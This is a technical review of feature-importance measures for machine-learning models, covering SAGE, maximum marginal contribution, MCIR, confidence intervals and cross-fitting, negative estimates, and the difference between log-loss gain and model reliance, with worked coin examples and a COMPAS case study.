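Covert and colleagues tested SAGE in 2020 on five data sets: telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank, bicycle rentals, German loan applicants, breast cancer subtypes, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, with each pixel as a feature. They used log loss for all but the bicycle data, where the model predicts a number and the loss is squared error. They computed all the SAGE values with marginal filling-in.

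Their main test was whether the scores can be added up. They drew random subsets of the features, 1,500 for MNIST and 5,000 for each of the other datasets, and trained a new model on each subset. They measured the correlation between the summed importance of a subset's features and the performance of the model trained on it.

| Data set | Features | Leave-one-out (retrained) | One-alone | Permutation | SAGE |
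|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 0.965 | 0.959 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.262 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | −0.037 | 0.872 | 0.858 | 0.861 |
| MNIST | 784 | −0.454 | 0.487 | 0.486 | 0.487 |

SAGE is best or close to best everywhere, but its lead over permutation is tiny, and one-alone scores beat it on the breast cancer data. The test may also be too easy. Covert and colleagues drew the size of each subset at random, and larger subsets have both a larger summed importance and a better model, so giving every feature the same score would probably produce a respectable correlation. The only clear result is that leave-one-out fails when many features overlap. Removing a single pixel makes almost no difference to a retrained digit classifier, so the pixel's score is mostly noise from training.

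A test on MNIST separated the methods more clearly by retraining models on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. SAGE was best at finding the important pixels, and one-alone scores were best at finding the unimportant ones.

SAGE seems more useful for finding faults. Covert and colleagues damaged one feature at a time in the bank's test data, as might happen if someone changed a database without telling the people who run the model. In one version, every month was off by one. In two others, the length of the phone call was in seconds or hours instead of the minutes the model expected. Accuracy fell each time, which showed that something was wrong but not where. Comparing the SAGE values with those from clean data pointed to the damaged column. This works because SAGE measures how well the fixed model predicts the labels. Retraining on the damaged data would have hidden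 the problem, since a new model can learn that the calls are in seconds.

Covert and colleagues also compared the computation their method needs with that of the obvious alternative, computing SHAP values of the loss for many cases and averaging them. Both methods give the same values, but averaging took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations, roughly in line with the size of the data set. Most of those evaluations go into making each case's explanation precise, which is unnecessary if only the average matters. They acknowledge that the gap would be smaller with less precise explanations for each case.

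### Should copies have to share?

Shapley's axioms were designed for dividing money. If two people do one person's job, it seems fair that they split the pay. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) doubt that it makes sense to split evidence about a disease in the same way.

Their example has three features, f1, f2 and f3, each a fair coin. The label is "yes" when f1 is on and at least one of f2 and f3 is on. With mutual information as the gain, the Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15 bits, so f1 is the most important. If the data also includes three copies of f1, then f1 and each copy get 0.15 bits, while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 bits each and rank highest.

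For example, f1 might be a protein in the blood. A scientist who suspects the mechanism behind it will measure other proteins that the same mechanism triggers. The more of them the scientist measures, the less important each one looks, so the best lead falls in the ranking because the scientist investigated it further.

Catav and colleagues propose three axioms of their own:

- A feature's importance is at least its leave-one-out score.
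- Removing other features from the data can't increase a feature's importance. Exclusive-or is the motivation, since each coin looks useless until the other is available.
- The importance is the smallest number that satisfies the other two axioms.

Only one formula fits, the largest amount that the feature adds to any subset:

$$\max_{S \subseteq D} \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The proof starts with the subset S to which the feature adds the most. If every feature outside S is removed except the one being scored, that feature's leave-one-out score equals this largest amount, so its importance in the smaller data set is at least as large. Putting the other features back can't lower its importance, so the same bound holds for the full data set. The largest amount also satisfies the first two axioms, so it is the smallest number that does.

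The table shows how adding three copies of f1 changes each score in the example. The figures for f2 apply to f3 as well.

| Score, in bits | f1 | f2 | f1, with copies | f2, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One-alone | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.549 | 0.049 |
| Shapley | 0.651 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 0.182 |
| Maximum contribution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Copying a feature doesn't change its maximum score. The maximum gives 0.531 bits to both X1 and X2, and 1 bit to each coin in the exclusive-or, so it credits the copied features that leave-one-out misses and the coins that one-alone misses. However, the scores no longer sum to the total. Here they sum to 1.25 bits without the copies, while the label's entropy is 0.954 bits.

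Catav and colleagues compared the rules on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients, using logistic regressions retrained on each subset. They scored each ranking by how high it placed genes already known to be linked to the disease, with 1 as a perfect score. For the top three genes, the maximum scored 1.00, Shapley 0.77 and leave-one-out 0.30. When they added three copies of the top gene, it fell in the Shapley ranking and the third gene took first place, while the top of the maximum's ranking did not change. Copying the top feature in six other data sets always cut its Shapley value, but it lost first place in only two of them.

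One-alone scores did as well as the maximum for the top three, five and ten genes, and they need only 50 models. Catav and colleagues infer that these genes rarely work in combination. If every feature adds the most when nothing else is known, the maximum equals the one-alone score. So the experiment supports ignoring overlap when ranking genes, but it is a weak test of the maximum.

The maximum can also mislead, because it reports a feature's best case even when the subset that produces it is unusual. When the gains are noisy estimates, chance has often inflated the largest difference. If we know which features are near-copies, a simpler remedy is to add up their Shapley values. The four copies of f1 total 0.59 bits, not far below the original 0.65 and well above f2's value.

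### Counting only what the neighbours lack

*MCIR*, or Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026), goes to the opposite extreme and credits a feature only for information that its correlated neighbours don't have. Unlike the other methods, it measures information about the model's output, which it treats as a random quantity Q, and doesn't use the true label.

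For each feature, the method picks a small set of neighbours N, usually the features most strongly correlated with it. It then estimates two quantities:

$$U = I(Q; X_i \mid X_N) \qquad J = I(Q; X_i, X_N)$$

U is what the feature adds to its neighbours, and J is what the feature and its neighbours carry together. The score is

$$\frac{2U}{U + J}$$

U is never larger than J, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If the neighbours carry 0.3 bits about the output and the feature adds 0.1, then U is 0.1, J is 0.4 and the score is 0.4. Conditioning on a few neighbours is a compromise. The leave-one-out method conditions on all the other features, which makes the information very hard to estimate from limited data.

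If X1 and X2 are each other's neighbours, both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues accept this and note that correlations alone can't show which of two exact copies is the original. A zero for X1 is still awkward for a method meant to explain a model, since this model uses only X1.

Exclusive-or causes a different problem. A and B are uncorrelated, so a search for correlated neighbours won't pair them. With no neighbours, U and J both equal the information that a coin carries by itself, which is zero, and the method sets the score to zero. Because the score is a proportion, a feature with no neighbours scores exactly 1 if it carries any information, whether half a bit or a thousandth of a bit. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the feature matters much to the model.

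MCIR does best on near-copies, as it should. In simulated household electricity data, Sengupta and colleagues added up to 40 noisy copies of the most important feature and measured how much the ranking of the original features changed, on a scale from 0 (same order) to 2 (reversed). With 10 or more copies, MCIR scored about 0.5 and plain mutual information about 1.3. With five copies, though, mutual information kept the order perfectly and MCIR didn't.

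They also compared MCIR with leave-one-out and with a Shapley method that divides up the variance of the model's output. The data included proxies, which are features that mostly repeat information in the original features. The Shapley method gave the proxies 66% of the credit, while MCIR and leave-one-out each gave them about 1%. Whether that is a flaw in the Shapley method depends on whether proxies deserve credit. Deleting features in the Shapley method's order worsened the model's predictions slightly faster than deleting them in MCIR's order, and much faster than deleting them in leave-one-out's order.

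Results on real data were mixed. One data set has 561 features computed from smartphone sensors, and the model guesses whether the owner is walking, sitting or doing something else. MCIR and SAGE shared only about two of their top 20 features. When Sengupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on 60% of the cases, MCIR's top 30 changed more than those of three other methods. The ranking also depends on how the information is estimated. On the electricity data, two standard estimators agreed on only about half of the top ten features.

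### Matching the score to the decision

*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the SLDS statistics group at LMU Munich, distinguishes three questions about a feature: whether it causes the prediction, whether it contains information about the label, and whether the model needs it to perform as well as it does. The answers agree only in special cases, and much of the disagreement about importance scores comes from people asking different questions.

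If the hospital wants to stop paying for one laboratory test, it should use leave-one-out scores, preferably from retrained models, because they estimate what it would lose by dropping each test. It should recompute the scores before dropping another, or it may drop two tests that provide the same useful information. A clinic that can afford only one test should use one-alone scores. The maximum contribution suits a researcher looking for leads on heart disease, who wants every promising measurement ranked near the top, including duplicates. One-alone scores would also do if combinations of measurements are unlikely to matter. MCIR is suited to finding features that provide information about the model's output that similar features don't.

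Shapley values don't correspond to any of these decisions. X1's share of 0.2655 bits is neither the loss from dropping X1 nor the gain from buying it. Shapley values are a good accounting rule when the shares have to add up to the total, for instance in a report that breaks down a model's 0.5 bits by source, or in monitoring, where you have to trace a drop in the total to a column.

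## Sampling error, overfitting and negative estimates

The coin model's log-loss gain of 0.531 bits is an average over infinitely many flips. A test set of a few hundred or thousand cases gives a somewhat different figure, so a small difference between two features may be due to chance. How much to trust an estimate depends on whether the model already exists or still has to be trained.

### One fixed model

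When an analyst scores a fixed model on held-out cases, the gain is the average of one number per case. For the coin model, this number is 0.848 bits with probability 0.9 and −2.322 bits with probability 0.1. The two values are 3.170 bits apart, so the standard deviation is 3.170 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.951 bits. The standard error of the average is 0.951/√n for n flips, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 0.06 bits with 1,000 flips. Narrowing this to 0.01 bits would take about 35,000 flips.

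Overconfident models need more test data. If the model gives 0.999 to the label X1 indicates, the interval with 1,000 flips is ±0.19 bits, because the average depends heavily on how many confident mistakes the test set happens to contain. The formula can also fail badly when such mistakes are rare. If one occurs once in 1,000 cases on average, a test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the interval will then be misleadingly narrow.

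A more cautious interval requires a cap on the log loss, which developers can guarantee by never letting a probability fall below some minimum. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the standard result. If the log loss always lies between 0 and F, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true average is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

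of the average on n cases. For the coin model, F is 3.322 bits, and 1,000 flips give 0.14 bits either side. This is more than twice as wide as the usual interval, but it is valid for any sample size.

### Comparing feature sets on the same cases

In the earlier example, X1 is always right when the flag is raised. A model that uses both X1 and the flag and gives the true probabilities has an expected log loss 0.108 bits lower than a model that uses only X1.

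If an analyst scores the two models on separate sets of 1,000 flips, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores is ±0.072 bits. Scoring both models on the same 1,000 flips and averaging the flip-by-flip differences narrows the interval to ±0.021 bits. Separate test sets would need about twelve times as many flips to match this.

Pairing helps because the same flips are hard for both models. When X1 is wrong, their log losses are 3.322 and 2.322 bits, both far above average, and most of this shared bad luck cancels in the subtraction. In general, for models A and B,

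$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell_A - \ell_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\ell_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\ell_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_A, \ell_B)$$

Anyone comparing feature subsets should score them all on the same cases and keep the log loss for each case, because the averages alone aren't enough to compute the paired interval.

### Scores on the training data are too good

Training fits a model partly to noise in its training data, so its log loss is lower on that data than on new data. Subtracting the training loss of a model with a feature from that of a model without it doesn't remove this bias. As *Conditional mutual information is just log-loss gain* explains, the model with the extra feature has more freedom to fit noise, so a useless feature appears to add information.

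A standard large-sample approximation for logistic regression is that, with n training cases, each useless feature raises the gain on the training data by about 1/(2n) nats and lowers the gain on new cases by the same amount. With 1,000 patients, 33 useless laboratory values would appear to add 0.024 bits but would lower the gain on new patients by 0.024 bits, and the loss can be much larger with flexible models.

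Estimating mutual information by counting frequencies has the same upward bias. *Spatial-Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (2026) gives an example from tissue samples. Even if 18% of cells are positive at every distance from a boundary, a sample might show 15% at one distance and 21% at another, and the formula counts these chance differences as information. A column of patient numbers is an extreme case. Each number occurs only once, so it determines the label within the sample, and the estimate equals the label's entire entropy even though the numbers may not help predict the next patient's label.

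Cross-fitting avoids this bias and still uses every case for scoring:

1. Divide the cases at random into, say, five parts.
2. Leave one part out. Train two models on the other four, one with the feature and one without.
3. For each case in the part left out, subtract the log loss of the model with the feature from that of the model without it.
4. Repeat for the other parts, and average the differences over all the cases.

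The blog post tested this on 8,000 simulated cases at each of several levels of overlap between two features. Its estimates of what the second feature added were within about one standard error of the true values, including when those values were close to zero.

### Luck in training

The paired interval takes the trained models as given. It allows for luck in the test set but not in training.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives two reasons why the errors of separately trained models don't cancel. Optimisation can end in a different place each time, so even two models with the same features can have different losses. Models with different numbers of features also tend to have errors of different sizes.

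They instead keep one model and replace the feature's values with ones filled in conditional on the other features. If the model has learned to ignore a useless feature, replacing it doesn't change the predictions, even if the new values are poor. For a linear model with normally distributed features and squared error, they prove that the bias for a useless feature falls in proportion to 1/n² with this method, but only 1/n with retraining.

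A simulation in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) illustrates how badly training error can distort an interval. Zhao and Williamson simulated 1,000 cases with 60 features, only two of which affected a yes-or-no outcome. They trained 500 models, each on a random 80% of the cases and 80% of the features. For each case, they averaged the predictions of the models that hadn't trained on it, then averaged again using only those of these models that were also trained without a given feature. They estimated that feature's importance as the resulting rise in squared error.

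With the best possible predictors, each of the two useful features would have had an importance of 0.071. Logistic regressions, which suited the data, gave 0.069 on average, and 92% of their 95% intervals contained the true value. The weakest of three kinds of random forest gave 0.036, and at most 8% of the intervals for any of the three kinds contained the true value. Zhao and Williamson show that the gap between a feature's importance under fitted models and under the best possible ones is the difference between the excess losses of the fitted models with and without the feature, as for log loss earlier, and more test cases won't close it.

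Training several copies with different random seeds shows how much the scores depend on the seed. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT four times for one pass through SNLI, and the scores for single cases had correlations of 0.877 to 0.895 between runs. So a case's score mostly doesn't depend on the seed. But a correlation ignores any shift that affects all the scores equally, so this doesn't show that the average, which estimates the usable information, is equally stable. Scores are also less consistent when there is less usable information. Scores from different model types had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar data set CoLA.

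For neural networks that estimate mutual information directly, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) suggests that random starting weights and optimisation probably contribute more variance than the sample size does. It recommends that the software return "estimation unreliable" when its checks fail, which seems better than returning a precise-looking number.

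### Intervals for the best possible models

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a feature's importance as the predictive performance that the best possible predictor loses without it. One of their measures is the log-loss gain divided by the label's entropy. The best predictors are unknown, so the analyst approximates them with trained models, and one might expect the training errors to outweigh all other sources of error.

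Small errors in the fitted models add very little loss, because the best predictor is at the minimum of the loss. In the coin example, predicting 0.89 instead of 0.9 raises the expected loss by only 0.0008 bits. Predicting 0.88 doubles the error and raises the loss by 0.0029 bits, almost four times as much. The added loss grows roughly with the square of the error. If the models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the loss they add shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate for ordinary sampling error. The paired interval is then valid in large samples for any feature whose importance isn't zero. For log loss, the proof also requires the predicted probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1.

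Without cross-fitting, the theory also holds only if the models are not too flexible. In simulations that measured importance by accuracy, Williamson and colleagues found that intervals from random forests fell short of 95% coverage without cross-fitting and approached it with cross-fitting as the sample grew. But the sample may need to be very large. In Zhao and Williamson's simulation with 1,000 cases, intervals from a version of this method with a random forest covered the true value only 57.5% of the time.

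### Why zero is hard to test

Analysts often want to know whether a feature adds anything at all, but the usual confidence interval is unreliable for this question. If the feature is useless, the best predictors with and without it are identical, so their log losses are equal on every case. The main source of sampling error then disappears, leaving the errors from training the two models, which generally don't follow a normal distribution. A test that assumes they do may give far too many false positives or almost none, depending on how the analyst trained the models.

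Williamson and colleagues solve this by scoring the full model on one half of the data and the reduced model on the other half. Each average then has ordinary sampling error, even if the feature is useless. However, the scores are no longer paired, which makes the estimated difference less precise. With 1,000 flips split this way, the interval for the flag's contribution would be 0.108 ± 0.102 bits, which barely excludes zero.

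In their own simulations, the cross-fitted version of this test kept false positives at the intended rate. But in a linear simulation with 100 features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that the test often missed useful features and needed a large sample to control false positives. They tried two alternatives on breast cancer data to which they had added a useless feature. Widening the intervals by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows was so cautious that it identified no important features. A paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences in loss by size, identified some while controlling false positives. But ranks give little weight to rare, very large losses, so this test can't replace an estimate in bits.

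Ordinary permutation has the same problem. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), a simple t-test on permutation importance gives too many false positives, especially when features are highly correlated. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) offers a test that compares the real result with those from many random reassignments of the feature. The test doesn't require splitting the data, but it assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't apply to copies like X1 and X2.

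With a large enough sample, even a trivial contribution can be distinguished from zero. Williamson and colleagues therefore also test whether a feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold, which is probably more useful to know for a hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a laboratory test.

### Guarantees for usable information and mutual information

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when someone estimates usable information from the same n cases used to fit the models. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

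$$\big|I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) - \hat I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The hat marks the estimate. B is the largest absolute value that any log-probability in the family can have. The other term contains ℜₙ, the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures the family's capacity to fit noise by how closely its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs attached to the cases. ℜₙ typically falls in proportion to 1/√n. A very flexible family makes this term large, but a very simple one may be unable to represent how the features relate to the label.

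The bound shows that usable information can be estimated from finite data, but it is too loose for routine use as a confidence interval. If a family for the coin example allows only probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, B is 3.322 bits. With 1,000 flips and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.57 bits, which is more than X1's usable information. Reducing that term to 0.06 bits would take about 90,000 flips.

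Mutual information has no comparable guarantee. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that reports a lower bound on mutual information and is correct at least 99% of the time for every data distribution. They prove that with N ≥ 50 cases, such a method reports at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is. This limit is 27 bits for 1,000 cases and 47 bits for a million.

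The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the label's entropy. Suppose every label in a sample of N is different. The population might have infinitely many labels or only several times N², and the sample would look much the same, just as a small group of people often has no shared birthdays. A method that must be right in both cases can't report more than about the logarithm of N².

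This limit affects the baseline, because a guaranteed lower bound on the gain needs a guaranteed lower bound on H(Y). Such a bound is easy to get for a yes-or-no label but hard when the "label" is a whole news article. Most classifiers are nowhere near the limit, since even 1,000 equally common labels have an entropy of only about 10 bits. The limit doesn't affect the measurement of one fixed model's log loss, which is an average over cases, has the ordinary interval given earlier, and can be computed without knowing how many labels exist. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) shows that valid intervals for mutual information exist if both variables have a known, finite number of values.

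### Training for too long

Held-out log loss can get much worse while accuracy hardly changes. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and estimated the usable information on test data after each epoch. The estimates were similar across models for the first three epochs, then diverged and declined. By the tenth epoch, the estimates were at their lowest for all four models, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

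They explain that the models become less certain of the correct label long before they start choosing the wrong one. Growing overconfidence in wrong answers would also produce this pattern, and recalibrating each version would help show how much it contributed. In either case, the information BERT could extract from SNLI hadn't changed. The later models were worse approximations to the best one. An analyst should choose the stopping point by log loss on a validation set and then estimate the gain on a separate test set, because the lowest of ten noisy losses is low partly by luck.

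Too little training data also lowers the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked for this by training BERT on increasing shares of SNLI. The average estimate was the same with 80% of the data as with all of it, so more data of the same kind probably wouldn't have raised it.

### What a negative estimate means

Mutual information is never negative, and neither is usable information for a family that satisfies optional ignorance. A negative estimate of either must therefore be an error. A fixed model's gain can be negative, however, because the model can predict worse than the baseline. The table lists the main causes of a negative result and a way to check for each.

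| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Chance in the test set | The interval includes zero, and the result may change sign with more test cases |
| Luck in training | The sign changes with the random seed |
| Overfitting | The gain is positive on the training data but negative on held-out data |
| Overconfidence | Temperature scaling, fitted on separate data, makes the gain positive |
| A change in the data | The gain is positive on held-out data from the original source but negative on newer data |

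Several causes can occur together, and overfitting often produces overconfidence. When the estimate compares two trained models, the model without the feature may also be better trained.

McAllester and Stratos estimated the mutual information between related news articles using two models, one that predicts an article by itself and one that predicts it after reading the related article. They subtracted the second model's log loss from the first's and got 120 bits. When they shuffled the pairs, the true value should have been close to zero, but the estimate was −2.38 bits, most likely because the model given an irrelevant article predicted slightly worse than the model given none. An error of this size hardly matters next to 120 bits, but it is larger than the most information any input can give about a yes-or-no label, which is 1 bit.

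A negative estimate can also come from the way a method compares models. In a second simulation, Zhao and Williamson divided 800 features into 14 overlapping groups, only three of which contained useful features. Each model in the ensemble received five groups. Over 500 repetitions, the 11 useless groups had average importances between −0.0050 and −0.0024, too consistent to be chance. This is probably because a model that doesn't receive a particular useless group is more likely to receive a useful one, so removing the useless group appears to improve the predictions.

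The average score for a single class can be negative even when the estimate has no error. Raising the probability of one label lowers the others, so a model can gain on one class and lose on the rest. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' SNLI results, for example, the premise alone had a slightly negative mean score for two of the three classes. The three class means average to zero, as they should if the premise alone doesn't help predict the label.

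Replacing negative estimates with zero makes a chart easier to read, but it biases the estimates upward because it removes the errors below zero and keeps those above. Zhao and Williamson did this for one of their methods when they analysed HIV data. If 33 useless features each had a standard error of 0.03 bits, their estimates would add up to about zero on average, but to about 0.4 bits if the negative ones were replaced with zero.

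## Where log-loss gain and reliance differ

Scikit-learn's documentation page *Permutation feature importance* first describes permutation as a way to measure what a feature contributes to a model's performance. Two sentences later, it treats the result as "how much the model relies on" the feature. It is easy to treat log-loss gain as a measure of reliance in the same way.

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output. Reliance therefore depends only on the model and its inputs, while log-loss gain also depends on the true labels. Correcting wrong labels in the test data changes the features' gains, even though the model is unchanged. The two quantities often agree in practice, but they can differ in at least four ways.

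### Dependence without benefit

Suppose a version of the coin model bases its confidence on X3, the unrelated coin. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label indicated by X1 when X3 is 1, and 0.81 when X3 is 0. X1 is right 90% of the time either way, so the log loss is 0.677 bits when X3 is 1 and 0.513 bits when X3 is 0, or 0.595 bits on average. Withholding X3 averages the two predictions to 0.9, and the log loss falls to 0.469 bits. X3's contribution, given X1, is therefore −0.126 bits.

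This happens with every feature that is unrelated to the label and the other features. By Jensen's inequality, averaging over such a feature can only reduce the log loss, so its contribution is negative if the model uses it and zero if the model doesn't. Ranking features from highest to lowest contribution therefore puts X3 below X2, which the model doesn't use.

A negative contribution can also be evidence that the classifier uses a feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* explains that, with marginal filling-in, a feature that can't affect the output gets exactly zero in every comparison. Any other value, positive or negative, shows that the output depends on the feature, unless the value comes from sampling error. But small negative scores look like noise, and many people ignore them or replace them with zero.

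Permutation doesn't detect the model's reliance on X3. X3 is a column of unrelated coin flips, so shuffling it leaves the log loss at 0.595 bits. Someone who followed the scikit-learn page would conclude that the model doesn't rely on X3, even though flipping X3 moves the probability between 0.99 and 0.81.

Overfitting produces the same pattern in real models, because an overfitted model has learned to respond to features that don't help with new cases. *Feature Importance*, a textbook chapter, describes such a model, whose features looked unimportant on test data, and its author couldn't decide whether training or test data gave the more desirable answer. The test data correctly show that the features don't improve performance on new cases, but the model still relies on them, since it responds to its inputs in the same way whichever data set they come from.

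### Output information

One way to remove the true labels from the calculation is to replace each one with a label Ŷ drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities for that case. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.81, then Ŷ is heads 81% of the time, regardless of how the coin landed. The output information of a feature is the information that the feature carries about Ŷ.

The derivation uses the restricted model for conditional filling-in. The full model f gives the true probabilities of Ŷ, because Ŷ comes from f. The restricted model f_K averages f over all cases with the same known values, so it gives the true probabilities of Ŷ for someone who knows only those values. With X_W for the withheld features, the expected divergence between the two models is

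$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(f(\cdot \mid X) \,\|\, f_K(\cdot \mid X_K))\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(\hat Y \mid X)}{f_K(\hat Y \mid X_K)}\right]$$

$$= H(\hat Y \mid X_K) - H(\hat Y \mid X_K, X_W) = I(\hat Y; X_W \mid X_K)$$

Withholding features therefore moves the predictions by an average distance equal to the information those features add about the model's own label. Covert and colleagues derive the same difference of entropies in proving that conditional filling-in stays closest to the full model.

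The model's predictions have an entropy of 0.081 bits when X3 is 1 and 0.701 bits when X3 is 0, or 0.391 bits on average. Without X3, the prediction is always 0.9, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.078 bits, is X3's output information given X1. It is positive, as it should be for a feature that changes the output, and it can be computed without labels.

The Shapley formula can divide output information among features. Watson and colleagues show that the shares are the same whether one measures each subset by divergence or by cross-entropy, because the two differ only by the entropy of the full prediction, which doesn't depend on the subset.

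The squared-error version is older. Statisticians who study a function's sensitivity to its inputs measure how much of the output's variance each input explains. In their survey of removal methods, Covert and colleagues describe this as measuring influence on the output rather than performance.

For the Bayes classifier, Ŷ and the true label have the same distribution given the features, so output information and log-loss gain are equal. They differ in the X3 example only because the model is imperfect.

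Output information doesn't measure whether a model's dependence on a feature is useful or harmful. Suppose X3 actually marked the flips on which X1 is right 99% of the time instead of 81%. The same model would then give the true probabilities, and X3's log-loss gain would be 0.078 bits instead of −0.126. Its output information would be 0.078 bits in both cases. A more extreme model assigns probability 0.9 to the opposite of the label X1 indicates. X1's output information is still 0.531 bits, as in the good model, but its log-loss gain is −2.005 bits.

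Confidence also raises output information. The overconfident coin model gives probability 0.999 to the label that X1 indicates. Its log-loss gain is 0.002 bits, but X1's output information is 0.989 bits. The high output information is reasonable for a measure of dependence, since flipping X1 changes the probability of the label it originally indicated from 0.999 to 0.001.

Conditional filling-in again gives X2 credit, although the model doesn't use it. To measure reliance, an analyst can instead draw the feature's value independently of the others, for both the full and the restricted predictions. The derivation above still holds, because it applies to any distribution of inputs. X1 then gets 0.531 bits and X2 gets zero. The result is zero only if swapping the feature's values between cases would never change the output. However, some of the swapped cases may be impossible.

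Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, measure movement of this kind around a single input. They add bell-curve noise to the input and calculate, for each label y,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_y \log \frac{f_y}{\mathbb{E}[f_y]}\right]$$

where f_y is the probability that the model gives to y. This quantity, the functional entropy, is zero only if the probability stays constant under the noise. Its sum over all labels is the mutual information between the noisy input and Ŷ, which makes it a local form of output information. It is hard to estimate directly, so Gat and colleagues use an upper bound based on the model's gradients, meaning the rates at which the output changes with each input. This suits pixels and sound waves better than coins, which have no values in between.

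### Equal loss, different reliance

The running model uses only X1. A second model that uses only X2 makes the same prediction on every real flip, because X2 is a copy of X1. The two models must therefore have the same log loss, calibration, accuracy and any other score based on their predictions for unaltered cases.

The models perform differently once the copied columns no longer match. If a software update fills the X2 column with random values, the first model's log loss stays at 0.469 bits, while the second model's rises to 1.737 bits. Marginal filling-in can reveal this difference in advance because it artificially breaks the match between the columns.

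Real data rarely contain exact copies, but they often allow many different models to predict about equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, studied how much reliance can vary among such models. They measure a single model's reliance on a feature by a ratio:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss with the feature shuffled}}{\text{expected loss with the data intact}}$$

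A ratio of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference. The running model scores 1.737/0.469 = 3.70 for X1 and 1 for X2. (The ratio shares permutation's weaknesses. X3 would score 1 in the model that uses it to set its confidence, and the model that reads X1 backwards would score 0.58, because shuffling improves its predictions.)

Next, they choose a reference model and a tolerance, and take every model in a family whose expected loss is at most the reference model's plus the tolerance. They call this the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the set is called model class reliance. If even the lowest ratio is large, every good model in the family relies heavily on the feature. If even the highest is close to 1, analysts can drop the feature with little increase in loss.

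In the coin example, a logistic regression gives one weight to X1 and another to X2. Only the sum of the weights matters on real flips, so infinitely many models are equally good. If neither weight can be negative, reliance on X1 ranges from 1 to 3.70. If X2's weight can be negative, X1's weight can grow to compensate, and the range has no upper limit. The range therefore depends on which weights the model family allows, and Fisher and colleagues limit the size of the weights in theirs.

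They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They couldn't inspect COMPAS itself, but they had its violence scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained flexible models to predict those scores from age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex, then set the tolerance at 10% of the loss. The table shows the results.

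| Features shuffled | Reference model | Range across good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in COMPAS scores. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that some good model in their family relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. Even under that assumption, the range includes 1, which means no reliance, so it doesn't show whether COMPAS uses race or sex at all. It does give an upper limit, which a single model can't provide.

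They also retrained the model without race and sex, which gives a measure of the training procedure rather than of any one model. The retrained model predicted the scores slightly better than the model that used race and sex.

Combining models has a similar drawback. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends measuring importance on one merged model instead of averaging the importance scores of separate models, because imperfect models are the main source of error in leave-one-out and SAGE scores. This is good advice for learning about the data, but an average of the X1 model and the X2 model uses both features, so its scores describe neither original model.

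### Rare cases

A feature can determine the answer in a few cases and still have a tiny gain, because the gain is an average over all cases. Suppose a genetic marker matters only for the one patient in 1,000 who has a certain blood disorder, and the model already has the disorder as an input. If the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the marker's gain for these patients is at most 1 bit, reached when the marker settles an outcome that was otherwise equally likely to be yes or no. Averaged over all patients, the gain is at most 0.001 bits.

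The limit is about eleven times higher if the feature itself identifies the rare cases. Let T be a trigger that is on for one input in 1,000, unrelated to the other inputs, and suppose it reverses an answer that would otherwise be certain. A forecaster who can't observe T has to allow for a reversal every time, so T also helps slightly when it is off. Its contribution, given the other inputs, equals its own entropy:

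$$0.001 \log_2 1000 + 0.999 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.999} = 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

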